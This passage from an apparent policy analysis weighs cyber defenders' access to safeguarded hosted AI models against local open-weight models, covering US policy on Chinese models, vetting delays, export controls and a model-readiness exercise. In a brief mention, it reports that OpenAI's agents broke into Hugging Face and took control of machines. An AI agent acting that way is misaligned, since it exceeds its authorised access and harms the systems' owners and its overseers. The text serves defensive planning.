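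American policy may also restrict the choice. In a report published on 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models a security risk. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models. They warn that removing the Chinese models later would take years.

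These recommendations are not law, but if adopted they would affect some of the defenders who most need a fallback. A power company or federal contractor that had prepared GLM-5.2 would have to replace it and repeat its tests. Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model in Doria and colleagues' comparison, is Chinese, and the American open-weight models did much worse in the standard set-up. A ban would therefore probably leave these defenders with a weaker fallback until better American models appear.

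The chairs' concern is reasonable, though running a model on an isolated network removes part of the risk by preventing it from sending evidence to its developer. Isolation would not reveal a hidden bias in how the model judges certain files. A defender who wants to be ready for either outcome can keep the agent software independent of any one model and test an American model now, even if a Chinese one scores higher.

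### Whether vetting is fast enough

Some applicants got access quickly. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's filters in the morning and got approval about three hours later. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the IT equipment and services seller WWT, mentions approvals within a business day. These are selected successes, and AppSec Santa suggests that early approvals went mainly to people with published security work and a clear link to an organisation. Anthropic has shortened its target for Defense Access from seven business days in early October to two days, but it does not say how often it meets the target.

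A two-day wait for an answer is too long for containment, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face took control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. If Hugging Face had applied when the agents entered its production systems on 11 July, an answer two days later would have arrived at about the time it shut them out. The answer would still have been useful for the investigation, which took much longer. Applicants who are turned down must wait seven days before reapplying.

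Rob T. Lee, writing for SANS, concludes that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." He is right if the team applies for the exception during the incident. An account that the provider has already approved and the team has tested is a reasonable first choice, but it may depend on the company's login system, a weakness Lee does not mention. If the intruder controls that system, responders may have to shut it down and could lose access to the hosted model at the same time. The intruder might also use the approved account.

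### Small organisations and foreign responders

Small organisations are not formally excluded. Individuals can apply for either programme, and Anthropic accepts applications from users of its cheaper paid plans. The practical obstacles are the login requirements and having to describe regular security work. A company whose only technician handles all its IT may not think of applying until it has an incident. For that company, a contract with an approved response firm is more realistic than an account or a local model.

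Foreign responders also risk being refused access because of where they work. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers an applicant's legal environment, whether someone could divert the capabilities, and whether a government could compel access. It also says the company is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are sensible, but a legitimate responder can do little about the country they work in.

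Even an approved foreign team can lose access because of a US government decision. The US export controls of June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. O'Connor explains that nobody could check every user's nationality in real time, so Anthropic had to switch the models off worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls lasted 19 days and that Mythos returned first to a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A hospital outside the US therefore has a stronger reason than an American one to keep a local model, because a government can't remotely switch off a downloaded copy.

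### Whether wider access would help attackers more

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the providers' problem as giving defenders better tools without giving hackers the same abilities. WWT and O'Connor agree with Talos that the present restrictions mostly hurt defenders. That is a good reason to give vetted defenders more access, but a poor reason to give it to everyone, because the hosted models may still be better at writing exploits.

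Even imperfect vetting can change whether a provider should answer requests for help with malware. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 people who want this help would misuse it. Under the rule from the previous section, if misuse does 99 times as much harm as a refusal, the provider should block requests when the chance of misuse is above 1%. Here it is 2%, so the provider should block them. Now suppose that vetting rejects 90% of the misusers and admits 80% of the legitimate applicants. The provider admits two misusers and 784 defenders, which lowers the chance of misuse to about 0.25%. It should then answer the people it admits, though the other 196 defenders still get no help.

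These numbers are invented, and the providers' programme descriptions include no real figures for wrongly rejected applicants or for approved accounts later misused. Without them, nobody can say how far access should be widened. The case for wider access is strongest for the kind of work Defense Access covers, because an explanation of existing malware usually helps an attacker less than a new exploit does. It is weaker for the tiers that produce exploits, where a single stolen account could do much more damage. That risk justifies strict login rules, even though they burden small teams.

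Verified access also removes some protection against the agent itself. OpenAI warns that reducing a model's safeguards adds risks of misalignment as well as misuse, and its own agents' attack on Hugging Face is an example. It advises isolating such agents, defining which systems they may touch and reviewing their actions, which is much the same advice as for any agent in a malware lab. A lab that gets verified access therefore has reason to tighten its controls before using it.

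### A readiness exercise

A team can learn most of what it needs to know about a model by testing it on old cases. The team could start with about 20 whose answers it has confirmed, including disguised scripts, logs of real attack commands, memory images and cleanup plans. Before sending a case to a hosted model, the team should remove customers' data and working passwords but leave in the attack commands, because a log without them would not test the model's filters.

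The team then runs each case several times on every approved model, using the accounts, agent software and tools it would use in an incident. For each run, it records whether the model refused, a filter blocked the request, the provider switched to a weaker model, a tool failed or the agent stopped early. The switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 is easy to overlook in an automated run because the agent still gets an answer. For completed runs, the team compares the findings with the confirmed answers, counts the false and missed ones, and records the time and cost.

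A team has to weigh refusals and errors together. Suppose a hosted model refuses two of the 20 cases and solves 17 of the other 18, while a local model refuses none but solves only 12. The hosted model is the better first choice. The local model's value as a fallback depends mostly on how it did on the two cases the hosted model refused. If it got both wrong, the team needs a different fallback. Even if the hosted model completes all 20 cases without a block, it could still be blocked in up to about 14% of similar investigations, so the team should keep a fallback.

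Next, the team rehearses switching to the local model. Someone stops the hosted model halfway through a case, preferably at a weekend, and the team measures how long the local model takes to produce its first correct finding. The responders start the server, connect it to the same tools and read-only evidence, and hand over notes containing only findings that someone has checked against the original records. The local model may have a smaller context window, so notes that suited the hosted model may be too long for it.

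One rehearsal should assume that the company's normal login system is unavailable, and another that both models have failed and the analysts have to continue by hand. The team should repeat the full set of cases whenever it changes a model or a provider changes its safeguards. Between full runs, two or three cases a month would be enough to reveal an expired credential or a local server that nobody has restarted since the last exercise.
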